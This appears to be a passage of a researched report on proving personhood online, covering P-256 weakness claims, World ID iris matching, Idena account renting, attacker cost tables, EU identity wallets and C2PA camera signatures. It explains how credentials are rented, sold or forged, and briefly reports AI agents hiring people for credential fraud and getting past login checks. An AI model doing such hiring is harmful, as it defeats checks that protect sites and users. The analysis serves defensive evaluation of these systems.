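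Most of the public clues point to elliptic curves, which match the strength of RSA with much shorter keys. In a March presentation for NIST, Regenscheid (2026) rated signatures on the 256-bit curve P-256 as equal to 3,072-bit RSA, both at 128 bits of security. The NSA has now told operators of national security systems to look for several algorithms, including any elliptic curve other than P-384 or P-521 and any pairing-based cryptography, which uses special curves. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the cryptographer Schneier (2026) reads this as a sign that someone has weakened elliptic curves, and adds that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken. Cryptographers use "broken" to mean weaker than expected, which may be far from a practical attack.

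The NSA's list is weak evidence by itself. Matishak and Martin note that the agency did not call the listed algorithms broken and that none of them has its approval for these systems anyway. Google's response is stronger evidence, because many websites will have to spend time and money on the change. Under the plan in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. But int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), a blog post that takes the threat seriously, concedes that no public paper explains the weakness or whether it extends to other curves. It is also unclear whether RSA is affected. The NSA did not list it, but Soghoian reports that the head of Cloudflare, which received a briefing, advised people to assume that the discoveries affect it too.

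| Where the schemes use it | Algorithm and size | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blind tokens in Porcelli's design | RSA, 2,048 bits | Not on the NSA's list, but shorter than the 3,072 bits the agency suggests as a stopgap |
| Privacy Pass tokens that only the issuer can check | Elliptic curve P-384 | Not on the list |
| Wallet credentials that Longfellow works with | Elliptic curve P-256 | On the list, and Schneier's source calls it broken |
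| Credentials with BBS signatures, another basis for zero-knowledge proofs | Pairings on the curve BLS12-381, about 255 bits | On the list |

A practical attack on P-256 would undermine both designs that start from a wallet. Someone who recovered a state's signing key could create identity records for people who do not exist. An honest issuer would give each of these fake people a full quota of tokens, so the limit on identities would fail. Longfellow's proofs rely on hash functions, not elliptic curves, so the attack would not break them, but a site still could not tell a forged record from a real one.

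If an attacker broke the underlying cryptography, privacy would survive better in some schemes than in others. Blinding hides a token completely, so even someone who had factored the issuer's key could not work out which token was Alice's. But in the simplest pseudonyms built on elliptic curves, her code is a point on the curve computed from her secret. An attacker who could reverse that step could take her code from the newspaper, recover the secret, compute her code on the depression forum and find her old posts. Switching to a new algorithm would prevent further forgeries but would not make those posts anonymous again.

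The 2024 premise therefore now depends on how quickly issuers replace their algorithms, not on a fixed limit of AI. It still holds in practice, since nobody has publicly shown an attack on a deployed credential. As of March, NIST's proposed timetable would have discouraged RSA and elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and banned them after 2035. NIST (2026) now wants organisations to move much faster to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

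Replacing the algorithms is harder for anonymous credentials than for ordinary websites. NIST's post-quantum signature standards have no blind version and no site-specific pseudonyms, so cryptographers would have to build and check those parts separately. The signatures are also larger. Regenscheid lists 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA, compared with 384 for 3,072-bit RSA. Schneier observes that cryptographers have studied the new algorithms for less time, which may leave more weaknesses for AI to find. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic has slightly less long-term confidence in the mathematics of ML-DSA because of its lattice results, although the company sees no practical break.

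## Have proof-of-personhood systems kept out machines and duplicates?

Proof-of-personhood systems have mostly succeeded in getting a living person to enrol, but have done much worse at making sure that this person controls the account afterwards. The most detailed evidence comes from Idena. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that 23 operators came to control about 40 per cent of Idena's accounts, even though a real person had passed the test for almost all of them.

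Porcelli's design could rely on states' existing registers of residents. A private project has no such register, so it must check for itself that each applicant is a living person who has not enrolled before.

### Ways of enrolling people

Blockchain projects ran most of the early proof-of-personhood experiments. Voting power on a blockchain usually depends on how much of its currency a member owns, which favours the rich, according to *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of personhood projects. Several projects aimed instead to give each person one vote, and often an equal share of new currency.

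| Method | Evidence of a living person | Evidence of a new person | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan (World) | A special camera checks for a live eye | No match with any earlier scan | Fooling the camera, or buying accounts |
| Social vouching (Proof of Humanity, BrightID) | Existing members vouch | Members can object to duplicates | Faked videos and colluding members |
| Simultaneous test (Idena) | Puzzles that programs fail | Everyone takes the test at once | Paying people to take it |

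Under Proof of Humanity, an applicant uploads a video with a refundable deposit, and an existing member vouches for her. Any verified member then has several days to challenge the application. If Kleros, an online court, confirms that she broke the rules, the challenger can take her deposit. Ohlhaver and colleagues cite a Kleros case in which the evidence included an accusation that one member ran false profiles. Such disputes show that the method can fail, but they don't show how often it does. The method also depends on members recognising a fake video, and the volunteers in the DF26 test recognised only about half of the fakes they saw. BrightID also relies on vouching but doesn't use a video.

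Simultaneous tests rely on the fact that nobody can be in two places at once. Some designs use a gathering instead of a test. People enter a hall, the doors close, and each person leaves with one token.

### How World ID works

World ID is the largest scheme of this kind. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, develops it for the World project, which was called Worldcoin until 2024. To get the strongest version, a person visits an Orb, a camera about the size of a football. According to Tools for Humanity's *Biometric Data Retention Policy* (2026), the Orb photographs the person's face and eyes and generates an iris code, a string of ones and zeros that describes the iris pattern. Depth and heat sensors help it reject printed pictures and screens.

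Two photographs of the same eye never give quite the same code, because the light and angle change. Software therefore counts the bits on which two codes differ. In an eight-bit example from *Quick Primer*, a Cambridge guide to the method, the codes 11000100 and 11011100 differ in the fourth and fifth places, so they disagree on two of eight bits, or 0.25. Codes from different eyes disagree on about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Because people tilt their heads, the software also shifts one code along the other and keeps the best match, which makes an accidental match somewhat more likely.

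The system treats two codes as the same person if they differ by less than a threshold. If the threshold is too low, someone can enrol again after a poor scan. If it is too high, the system turns away people who have never enrolled. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, a critical essay from 2023, reports that earlier versions made both mistakes.

The risk of wrongly turning away a new applicant grows with the number of people enrolled. Suppose two strangers' codes matched by accident once in a billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, about 2 per cent of new applicants would match somebody. With eight billion enrolled, the average applicant would match eight strangers, and almost nobody could join. Daugman concluded from trials with 1.2 trillion iris comparisons that a person's two irises together carry enough information to tell everyone on Earth apart. His conclusion applies to well-photographed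 irises and does not establish how accurate World's cameras and threshold are.

Tools for Humanity first ran the comparisons on its own server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, a copy of an older World white paper. World now splits each code between several organisations so that none of them holds a readable copy. To share a bit with the value 1, for example, software could give one organisation the random number 37 and another the number 64. They add up to 101, which leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 100, but neither number alone reveals the bit. If each organisation adds up its shares of many bits, the two totals combine in the same way to give the correct sum. Counting the bits that differ between two codes also requires multiplication, for which the organisations exchange more disguised numbers.

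Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* lists the operators as the research company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. World runs none of the computers. The system hides even the number of disagreements. It can make up to 50 million comparisons a second, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). At that rate, checking one code against 18 million others takes less than half a second.

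If the person is new, World adds an account to its register. The register is a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one short code represents the whole list. When a service requests proof, the person's phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds the key to some account on the list, and the service never receives the iris code.

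The phone also sends a nullifier, World's version of a site-specific pseudonym. According to World ID's *Crate world_id_primitives*, the software computes it from the user, the service and the action, so it differs between actions on the same site. Ines's council could refuse a second comment from her, but could not connect her first comment to her later vote on the town's budget. World also offers proofs for continuing a session, but these do not guarantee uniqueness.

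The scheme depends on the Orb, which WorldDAO describes as the only component that others must trust. Someone who modified an Orb could use it to create IDs for people who do not exist. World expects determined attackers to fool or compromise some Orbs, according to its white paper as quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues.

World also offers two weaker checks, an official identity document and a selfie. Biometric Update reports that World ranks the selfie lowest for assurance, the document in the middle and the Orb highest. Software compares the selfie with a stored face and judges whether the phone's camera is pointing at a live person. The selfie check is therefore a form of detection, and it faces the same improving video generators as the detectors described earlier. Each company that uses World ID chooses the level it requires, so a "verified" user on one service may have passed a much weaker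 check than a verified user on another.

### Eighteen million sign-ups

About 17.9 million people had signed up for World by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million (6 per cent) of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*. In 2023 the company had aimed for a billion. In June 2026 it began laying off staff, according to InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Business Insider's reporting. Some countries have also suspended World's scanning or investigated it over privacy.

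World pays people in its own cryptocurrency, which gave many of them a reason to sign up that had nothing to do with proving they were human. In 2023, a new member outside the United States received 25 tokens, worth about $59, and could claim one more each week. When the Orbs reached American cities in April 2025, people there could claim tokens too (Weiss, 2025). Some recruiters apparently paid cash as well. Prosecutors in Argentina investigated a newsstand operator who allegedly paid people about $20 for a scan, according to Alper's *Argentinian News Stand ‘Paid $20 to Scan Customers’ Irises’*.

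World said in April 2026 that people had used World ID more than 450 million times, or about 25 times per person. The company did not define a use or say how many were token claims. Someone who claimed tokens every week would reach 25 uses in less than six months, so the figure is poor evidence that other services want proof of personhood.

Better evidence comes from companies that have adopted World's verification. Tinder gives a badge to users in Japan, the United States and other markets who verify at an Orb, though it also offers them five free profile promotions. The band Thirty Seconds to Mars plans to reserve some tickets on its 2027 tour for verified people. Nusca (2026) reported in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that by October 2026 Zoom had added World's badges to video calls, and the investment firms Bain Capital and VanEck were adopting the technology.

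These companies have reasons to want proof that a customer or colleague is real, but it is unclear how much they would pay for it. World plans to charge businesses for each user they verify, but signumgc's investor newsletter, *Prevent Double Human*, reported in spring 2026 that the fee was not yet active. World has released its ID app in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that the strongest proof still requires a scan in person, so new users need to live near an Orb to get it.

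### Accounts for sale

Paying people to enrol also created a trade in accounts. In 2023 the Chinese cryptocurrency outlet BlockBeats reported that merchants were offering Cambodian sign-ups for less than $30, according to Biometric Update. BlockBeats did not establish whether they worked. World denied having a problem with black-market iris scans but acknowledged several hundred cases of fraud. Citation Needed describes people in Cambodia, Nigeria and elsewhere who took money to enrol and then handed their IDs to buyers, many of them in China, where World was not available. At the time World did not check whether the person who had enrolled still held the ID, and people who gave up their IDs could not get them back.

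Among later reports, Morse's *Grifters reportedly scammed Worldcoin out of almost $700,000 in crypto* describes a group in Berlin that profited from the token payments. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT shared a screenshot of verified accounts on sale for as little as $0.50 each, according to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*. These are asking prices, and an account may be cheap because its tokens are already spent or because it passed only a weak check. The listings show that a market exists, but not how many World IDs have been sold.

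### Renting people on Idena

Idena, a blockchain launched in August 2019, tried to prevent such sales. Every one to three weeks, all its members logged in at the same time and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed a set of photographs in two orders, only one of which told a story that made sense to a person. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, no program created fake accounts by solving these puzzles before May 2022. A few people were quick enough to keep two accounts, or very rarely three. The test was good at keeping out machines and mass duplicates, but modern AI, which now solves most CAPTCHAs, might well pass it.

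Members earned Idena's currency for taking the tests and for running software that maintained the blockchain. Idena locked a fifth of those earnings in the account. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the locked money, but doing so destroyed the identity. Buying an account was therefore risky, because the seller could keep a copy of the key and withdraw the money after the sale.

Operators hired people instead. Some gave them modified software that hid the secret key, so the workers could take the test but not control the account. In December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to take the tests for pay in local currency. An Indonesian operator later ran more than 1,400 accounts. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part, though it is unclear whether anyone paid them.

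To measure the practice, Ohlhaver and colleagues used Idena's public record of transactions. From March 2021, members could join a pool, a group of accounts that shared one computer, without giving the operator their keys. The researchers examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts and looked for signs that the operator held the keys anyway:

- Many accounts in a pool made the same transaction at the same moment or one after another.
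- Accounts sent the operator money that they had earned before joining the pool.
- When an account closed, its locked money went to the operator.

All 31 pools showed signs of shared keys, with minor exceptions in how money moved through two of them. Transfers between pools showed that some had the same owner, leaving 23 separate operators. In May 2022 these operators controlled about 40 per cent of Idena's accounts and the distribution of 48 per cent of its rewards. The three largest operators had 19 per cent of the accounts.

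The records show who held the keys but not what the workers understood or agreed to. Some members may have handed over their keys willingly, as people leave money with a broker. But two operators with about 14 per cent of the accounts said they paid people to take the tests, and the researchers found no advertisements for key-holding services and almost no complaints from customers. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman owns some of its currency, so the researchers had little reason to exaggerate its failure. They may have understated it, because they did not examine 84 smaller pools that held another 21.5 per cent of accounts.

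Hiring people was profitable because the rewards were far higher than local wages. The researchers estimate the median wage at $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. A test took about half an hour with preparation, so at those wages it would have cost an operator about $0.36 in Indonesia or $1.09 in Russia. An account earned a median of $14 per round. Even when the reward fell to $2, it covered the wages of five Indonesian workers, so an operator could use the income from existing accounts to recruit more.

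Warnings displayed during the tests did little to help, but a voting rule worked better. Idena gave each pool one vote, however many accounts it had, so in May 2022 the large pools held 61 per cent of accounts but only 2.4 per cent of votes. Independent members kept enough votes to change the system. This protection depended on operators grouping their accounts openly, which they did because running one computer was cheaper than running hundreds.

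### Why a lent credential looks genuine

A correct reply to a site's challenge shows only that someone used the right secret key. If Ines lends the landowner her phone, or taps "approve" whenever he sends her a request, her phone computes the same reply it would have computed for her own comment. The site receives no data about their arrangement, so better cryptography would not reveal it. The same is true if he steals the key or threatens her.

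Porcelli counts people who rent out their proofs as adversaries of the token scheme, but the scheme also lets people send programs to fetch pages for them. A site cannot tell a program that Ines sent from one whose operator paid for her tokens.

Privacy makes rented IDs harder to find. Idena's operators left traces in a public record, but someone who rented 1,000 World IDs would appear on each service as 1,000 unrelated codes, and the codes would differ between services. The services could still notice similar behaviour, but then they would be relying on detection again.

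One remedy is to check the holder's face at each use. World's app can compare a live selfie with the picture the Orb took, which makes a stolen or sold ID much less useful. But the holder can still be paid to look into the camera, and World's white paper acknowledges that software on the user's phone cannot be fully trusted.

If people who sell their World ID can go back to an Orb, cancel the old key and get a new one, buyers will pay less because they may soon lose what they bought. But sellers who receive regular payments have no reason to cancel. Recovery also helps victims of theft. World had not yet built it in December 2023, but its 2026 upgrade includes replacing keys and recovering accounts.

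Expiry dates and repeated tests have a similar limit. They eventually remove accounts whose owners have died or lost interest, and they force operators who buy accounts to pay the owners regularly instead of once. But operators can keep paying, as they did on Idena, where members were tested every few weeks and paid just as often.

Cryptographers have also designed proofs that a person has full use of her key and has not locked it into software that obeys a vote-buyer. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that such a proof shows only that somebody has full use of the key. On Idena, the operator was often the one who had it.

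### What 1,000 accounts cost

Since no system can rule out second identities, *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes measuring security by what an attacker pays for each additional identity. Ideally, a person's first identity would be free and any others would have infinite cost. The prices above allow a rough estimate of the cost of 1,000 accounts.

| Source of the accounts | Price per account | Cost of 1,000 |
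|---|---|---|
| No limit per person, using the CAPTCHA solvers Porcelli describes | $0.001 | $1 |
| World accounts at the lowest reported asking price | $0.50 | $500 |
| World sign-ups at the 2023 Cambodian price | Up to $30 | Up to $30,000 |
| Idena-style tests at Indonesian wages | $0.36 per test | $360 per test, or about $9,400 a year |
| Idena-style tests at Russian wages | $1.09 per test | $1,090 per test, or about $28,300 a year |

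The annual figures assume a test every two weeks. The table leaves out the cost of phones and recruiters and, in the first row, of email addresses and phone numbers. Even so, a limit per person makes the accounts hundreds or thousands of times more expensive. It also makes bans more expensive for spammers. If moderators removed all 1,000 accounts every day, a spammer on a site without a limit would spend another dollar a day on puzzles, while one who bought World accounts would spend at least $500 a day.

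A fraud still pays if each false identity earns more than it costs:

*v > c / q*

Here *v* is what one false identity earns, *c* is the price of one person's credential, and *q* is the number of identities that the credential allows on the site. World ID's developer guide similarly advises choosing the weakest check that costs more to cheat than the cheat would gain. Its example is a promotion worth $250 per customer, for which a phone number is too weak. Even the Orb may be too weak in that case, because at $30 per credential, a fraudster who claimed the promotion 1,000 times would spend $30,000 and collect $250,000. A reward of a few cents would not be worth stealing even at $0.50 per credential.

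Quotas can matter more than the price of a credential. If each person could comment only once, the landowner would need 5,000 people to post 5,000 comments about the river wall, at a cost of between $2,500 and $150,000. With Porcelli's tokens and a quota of 300, he would need 17 people, who would cost between $8.50 and $510 at the same prices and be much easier to find. An attacker who wanted a million World IDs would need one in every 18 people who have ever enrolled.

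Proof-of-personhood systems hardly affect frauds that need few accounts. A romance scammer can take thousands of dollars from one victim, so even $30 for a verified profile is a small expense, and the badge may make the victim more trusting.

Idena and World both paid people to enrol, which attracted those most willing to sell their credentials. A credential that people already need for other purposes, such as a government identity record, would probably cost more to rent, because its owner would have more to lose by lending it.

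## What can a verified credential prove to a website?

Idena and World had to work out for themselves whether each person signing up was new. States, banks, phone companies and employers already have records on people, so they can issue verified credentials without paying anyone to enrol. Such a credential proves to a website that the issuer has a record containing certain facts, and that the visitor can use the phone that holds the credential.

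What a credential can prove depends on what its issuer knows. A state can vouch for a name, a date of birth and a nationality. EU rules require each person's identity record to be unique within the country, so a website can use a state credential to limit each person to one account, although someone with ties to two countries may have a record in each. A bank has checked its customers' documents but can't tell how many accounts they hold elsewhere. A phone company knows who pays for a number, but one customer may pay for several. An employer's credential doesn't help count residents, but it can show that the person requesting an urgent transfer is the finance director.

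### One presentation, step by step

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is an app for storing and presenting credentials. Each member state must offer at least one, free to individuals. Its main credential is the state's identity record, which EU documents call person identification data.

The wallet uses *selective disclosure*, which lets a holder reveal some facts from a credential and withhold the rest. When the state issues Ines's record, its software joins each fact to a long random number, called a salt, and hashes the pair. The state then signs the list of hashes, together with an expiry date and a public key from Ines's phone. To reveal her surname, the phone sends the surname and its salt. The site hashes them and looks for the result on the signed list. The site cannot work out the other facts from their hashes. Without salts, it could discover her date of birth by hashing every date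 in the past century, fewer than 40,000, and looking for a match.

Suppose a relief fund pays flood victims online and needs Ines's name and date of birth.

1. The fund registers as a relying party, the EU's term for a verifier, and gets a certificate that identifies it to wallets.
2. Its site sends a request through her browser, naming the two facts it wants and including a fresh random number. W3C is still drafting the browser interface for such requests, but Chrome already supports it by default.
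3. The wallet checks the fund's certificate and shows Ines who is asking and for what. She approves.
4. Her phone sends the signed list, the two facts with their salts, and its own signature on the random number.
5. The site checks both signatures and the two hashes, and makes sure that the credential has not expired and that the state has not revoked it.

The state's signature covers the record and the phone's signature covers the random number. Neither covers Ines's claim that the water ruined her kitchen.

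A site can also ask for no facts, and the wallet then returns only the signed list and the phone's signature. A European Commission discussion paper cited by Porcelli accepts that having an identity record would be enough to indicate a human being, if a limit prevents reuse.

From 24 December 2026, the registration rule will stop unregistered websites from asking for people's identity records, but it is a heavy requirement for a site that only wants to know whether its visitors are people. Under x401, a draft protocol edited by staff of the companies Proof and Circle, each site would ask the wallet directly, so in the EU every newspaper, forum and blog that used it would have to register.

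Germany's existing online identity card sends unsigned data through a secure channel, and the channel itself shows the receiver that the data is genuine. The receiver can't prove this to anyone else. If a hacker copied the relief fund's database, a buyer could verify records from a wallet because they would carry the state's signature, but records from the card would be ordinary text. The German government nevertheless chose signed data for its wallet in October 2024, against the advice of security experts, according to *Das sind die Hürden zum Start der digitalen Brieftasche „d‑you“* (Leisegang, 2026).

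### What has shipped

The states' deadline for offering a wallet is also 24 December 2026, and most will miss it. Only three of the 27 had delivered one by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, an online tracker covering 37 countries, ten of them outside the EU, still showed three in production on 26 October, eight in public pilots and 22 in closed pilots. On 2 December Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian official, said that practically no country would be on time and that the Commission was still working on the certification requirements, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

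In October, the three wallets in production, those of Denmark, France and Italy, were still waiting for EU notification. Member states only have to trust credentials from notified wallets, as the OpenID Foundation's *As AltID launches, Danish media seek OIDF view* (2026) explains. A wallet counts as in production once people can download it, even if nobody has certified its security. The EU's cybersecurity agency wrote in early 2026 that "no EUDI Wallet has been deployed or certified", and it did not expect a security standard for wallets by the end of the year, according to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*.

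Denmark's wallet, AltID, came out in June 2026. After a user logs in with the national electronic ID and scans their passport chip, the app can prove their age or identity. Trinsic's *AltID (Denmark)*, a guide for businesses that want to accept the wallet, reports 281,390 users, or about one Dane in twenty. Any site may ask AltID for proof of age without registering, but only a Danish organisation may ask for identity data. A Swedish shop therefore cannot yet use the app to check a Danish customer's name, although the EU wallet is supposed to allow this kind of cross-border use.

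Germany plans to launch its wallet, d-you, on 2 January 2027, and IT Finanzmagazin's *D-You* (2026) still gave that date in late November. The app will hold only the identity card at first, with driving licences to follow. Leisegang reported in September that the federal security agency expected to publish its technical requirements at the end of the year, days before the launch, and that the government might postpone if security risks remained.

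### Driving licences and Aadhaar

One of the wallet's credential formats, the mobile document or mdoc, comes from the international standard for mobile driving licences. A mobile licence contains the same kind of signed list of salted hashes, so a driver can prove her age in a bar without showing her address. Its narrower purpose is to record a right to drive, and many adults have no licence. The standard also lets verifiers identify themselves but doesn't require it, so registration is an EU addition. Denmark's earlier licence app shows that people will use such credentials, since Danes have created 2.1 million digital licences in it since 2020, according to Identity Week's *Signicat signs contract with the Danish Agency for Digital Government*.

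India's Aadhaar, the world's largest identity scheme, works mainly through a central database. The government has given 12-digit numbers to more than 1.3 billion residents after recording their fingerprints and irises. To check a customer, an approved business typically sends the number and a fingerprint, face image or one-time code to the identity authority, which replies yes or no. A fingerprint check is better evidence of who is present than a signature from a phone, because the finger has to be there. But the authority learns of every check, and in 2018 India's Supreme Court cut the time it may keep those records from five years to six months. With the European wallet, the state takes no part when someone presents a credential.

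### How two sites can match one person

Selective disclosure hides facts but does not stop sites from recognising the credential. Suppose Ines also joins a forum for people with depression, which asks for her identity record with no facts disclosed. The forum receives the same signed list that the relief fund received, with the same hashes, state signature and phone's public key. If the two sites compare records, the forum learns her name from the fund. The state also has a copy of the list, so it could identify her to the forum too.

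The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, welcomed Adler and colleagues' paper on personhood credentials and called verifiable credentials "ideally suited" to the paper's requirements. An ordinary signed credential meets the limit of one credential per person but fails the requirement that nobody can link its uses to each other.

One remedy is for the state to give Ines's phone a batch of credentials, each with new salts, a new phone key and therefore a new signature. The phone uses each copy once, so the fund and the forum hold lists with nothing in common. However, the state can still recognise any copy a site sends it, because it made them all. The wallet's designers are still discussing batches for identity records.

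The other remedy is for the phone to keep the signed list private and send a zero-knowledge proof that the list would pass the site's checks. The Longfellow scheme does this for the mdocs that states already issue. It writes the checks as a circuit, a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications whose result is correct only if the state's signature is valid, the phone holds the right key, and the credential is neither expired nor revoked. The phone runs the circuit on the real credential and commits to every intermediate value by hashing them all, so that it can't change any of them afterwards. It then reveals random combinations of those values, masked so that they disclose nothing about the credential. If even one step had been altered, the combinations would almost certainly be inconsistent.

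The Commission has published a specification for Longfellow and another for proofs based on a different kind of signature. Member states would have to adopt that signature when they issue credentials. Longfellow is optional in the EU's reference software library, and its documentation there covers in-person use. Proofs that follow the Longfellow specification reveal which state issued the credential, so the only Maltese member of a small forum would stand out.

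| How the phone presents the record | Can two sites match the holder? | Can a site and the state match her? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same signed list each time | Yes | Yes | The ordinary method |
| Single-use copies | No | Yes | In the EU age-verification design, not yet settled for identity records |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | In use for age in Denmark, off in the EU reference wallet |

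The table assumes that the sites have no other clue, such as a disclosed name or a network address.

### The age-verification app

The EU's age-verification app already lets users prove almost anonymously that they are over a certain age. A provider checks the user's age once and sends the app a batch of signed, single-use statements confirming it. A site checks the signature against a trust list without receiving the user's documents. The specification's preferred method is a zero-knowledge proof, which the user may present repeatedly until the underlying statement expires. Sites that only check ages do not have to register. In April 2026 the Commission urged member states to make the app available by the end of the year. AltID's proof of age takes the same approach, using zero-knowledge proofs.

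The alternative is for people to show documents to each site or its contractor. Porcelli cites a study of US states that require age checks, in which one company served more than 60 per cent of the sites that verified ages. The company often asked for a photo of the visitor's face, a government ID and the name of the site they were visiting, and that information could reach other companies.

The app has only a short security record, and one documented weakness is in its batches of single-use copies. The issuer has seen every copy it issued, so it can identify a user if a site shows it one. Burmeister and colleagues, whose work Porcelli cites, found that a malicious issuer can also trace people through the values it signs in a batch. Each copy contains many numbers that should be random, and an issuer that chooses them can hide a mark in them. A zero-knowledge presentation keeps those numbers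 on the phone, so the weakness matters most where an app or site still falls back on plain single-use copies.

### Two routes to an anonymous proof

Porcelli's blind-signed tokens would work the same way for personhood. Only the token issuer contacts the wallet, so Porcelli reads the regulation as not requiring the sites to register. The age-verification specification supports that reading. The tokens are also more private than the age app's batches because the issuer never sees what it signs.

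The design also lets website publishers prove that they are people. The issuer would blind-sign a site's domain name, and the browser would show readers a badge indicating that a person vouches for the site. The badge would not reveal who the person is or whether the site's content is honest.

The landowner could exploit a flaw in stored tokens. A token is valid once at every site that accepts its issuer, so a site that receives one can use it elsewhere. Porcelli notes that this uses up part of the visitor's allowance without exposing her. But the landowner could also put up a page of flood photographs, collect tokens from 5,000 visitors, and use them to post 5,000 comments on the council's consultation. The council could prevent this by accepting only tokens made for its own site. Ines's browser would then have to contact the issuer when she visited, so the issuer would learn the time of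 her visit.

PACT, Mozilla's proposed browser credential, and MoLE, the set of draft internet protocols behind it, don't need an identity record. They start from something that is hard to get in bulk, such as a phone number, a subscription or a long-held account. The company that provides it endorses the customer, whose browser then gives a site a zero-knowledge proof that she has an endorsement from an accepted company. People can take part even if their state doesn't yet offer a digital wallet, or never does.

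The weakness, according to Porcelli, is that the relationship costs an attacker no more than it costs an honest user. If a working phone number cost $5, the landowner could buy 5,000 of them for $25,000 and reuse them at the next consultation. State identity records are harder to multiply because people can't buy a second one from a shop. The two routes may converge, since the MoLE drafts also allow an endorsement based on an mdoc from an accepted issuer. The drafts are still individual proposals that no standards body has adopted.

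### Who is at the keyboard?

A state credential shows that a record exists and that someone has used the phone linked to it. Like a proof of personhood, it looks equally valid if the owner has lent the phone to someone else. This is an everyday problem for age checks, because a fifteen-year-old using a parent's unlocked phone appears to any website to be over 18. The phone may require a fingerprint before it signs, but the site receives only the signature.

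Programs can also use the credential, which Porcelli's tokens deliberately allow, and some programs can hire people. Porcelli cites a study by Mehta of a marketplace where AI agents offer people work, including credential fraud and getting past login checks, at a median price of $25. At that price, the landowner would pay $125,000 for help from 5,000 people, but a fraudster who needs one verified account could easily afford $25.

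Cryptographers have proposed two ways to discourage token rental. One reveals the owner's identity if anyone uses her tokens more than a set number of times in one place. The other makes selling risky by letting the buyer steal the seller's secret key. Neither is part of the Privacy Pass standard, and both would need new cryptography in the wallet.

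## What does a signature made inside the camera prove?

Unlike a verified credential, which carries statements about a person, a camera's signature is about a file. Like the signature on the flood video, it can show that nobody has altered the file since signing, but not that the scene was real. It can also show that the camera recorded what was in front of its lens, but that depends on how well the device protects the steps between the sensor and the signature. Two people have already got genuine devices to sign pictures that no camera took.

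### From the sensor to the viewer

Suppose the person who filmed the flooded street also photographed it with a Google Pixel 10. The phone's camera app attaches a signed C2PA record, called a manifest, to every JPEG photo it takes (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*).

1. The phone's security chip generates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one inside the chip.
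2. Google checks that the phone is genuine and runs an unmodified operating system and the real camera app. It relies on device attestation, in which the phone's own hardware vouches for these facts. Google then issues a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to such a phone.
3. When the photographer presses the shutter, the phone turns the sensor's readings into a picture and computes its hash.
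4. The app writes the manifest, which contains the hash and the claim that a camera took the picture, and the chip signs it. The phone uses each key for only one photograph, so nobody can link two pictures by their keys.
5. A timestamp authority adds a signed statement of the time. This is usually a remote server, but the Pixel 10 can do the job offline with a protected clock that its user cannot change.
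6. A viewer's app recomputes the hash, checks the signatures and follows the certificate back to an authority on the trust list.

The trust list names the authorities that issue certificates, not individual cameras. Before a product can get certificates, it must pass a security evaluation under C2PA's rules. The certificate states the product's assurance level, which reflects how much scrutiny it passed. The programme started with two levels, and the Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*.

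Certificates expire, so a viewer who opens the flood photograph in ten years needs evidence that the phone signed it before the certificate expired. The timestamp provides that evidence by showing that the data existed by 9.16 this morning, but the data could be much older. The timestamp also covers only the data that went into the hash, and C2PA lets a file contain parts that the hash leaves out. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a picture of winning lottery numbers whose valid timestamp dates from hours before the draw.

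Even cropping a photo invalidates its original signature. Editing software that supports C2PA, such as Google Photos, therefore writes a new manifest that records the edit and refers to the earlier version, then signs the new file. The viewer then has to trust the editing software as well as the phone.

### Which cameras sign

| Device | What it signs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Every JPEG photograph from the built-in camera app | None for the user |
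| iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Photographs in a special Reference mode | Main camera only, and the user must switch it on |
| Canon EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | Photographs | Paid activation |
| Some Sony Alpha and Cinema Line cameras | Photographs, but not video | Licence |
| Nikon Z6III | Nothing new since Nikon suspended the service in September 2025, apart from cameras that kept their old certificates | See below |

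Leica's M11-P also signs its photographs. All these devices except the iPhones use C2PA. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reported in December 2026 that Sony sells its licences to individual photographers as well as news organisations. Most people's phones and cameras are not among these devices.

The iPhone's system, Reference Image, comes closest to the chip that Kherraz proposed, which would sign a picture before any software could touch it. Apple (2026) argues that other systems sign too late, after the phone's software has finished processing the picture. An attacker who controls the operating system, or who feeds false data into the connection from the sensor, can therefore change the picture before it is signed. In Reference mode, the iPhone's sensor signs its own readings immediately after capture.

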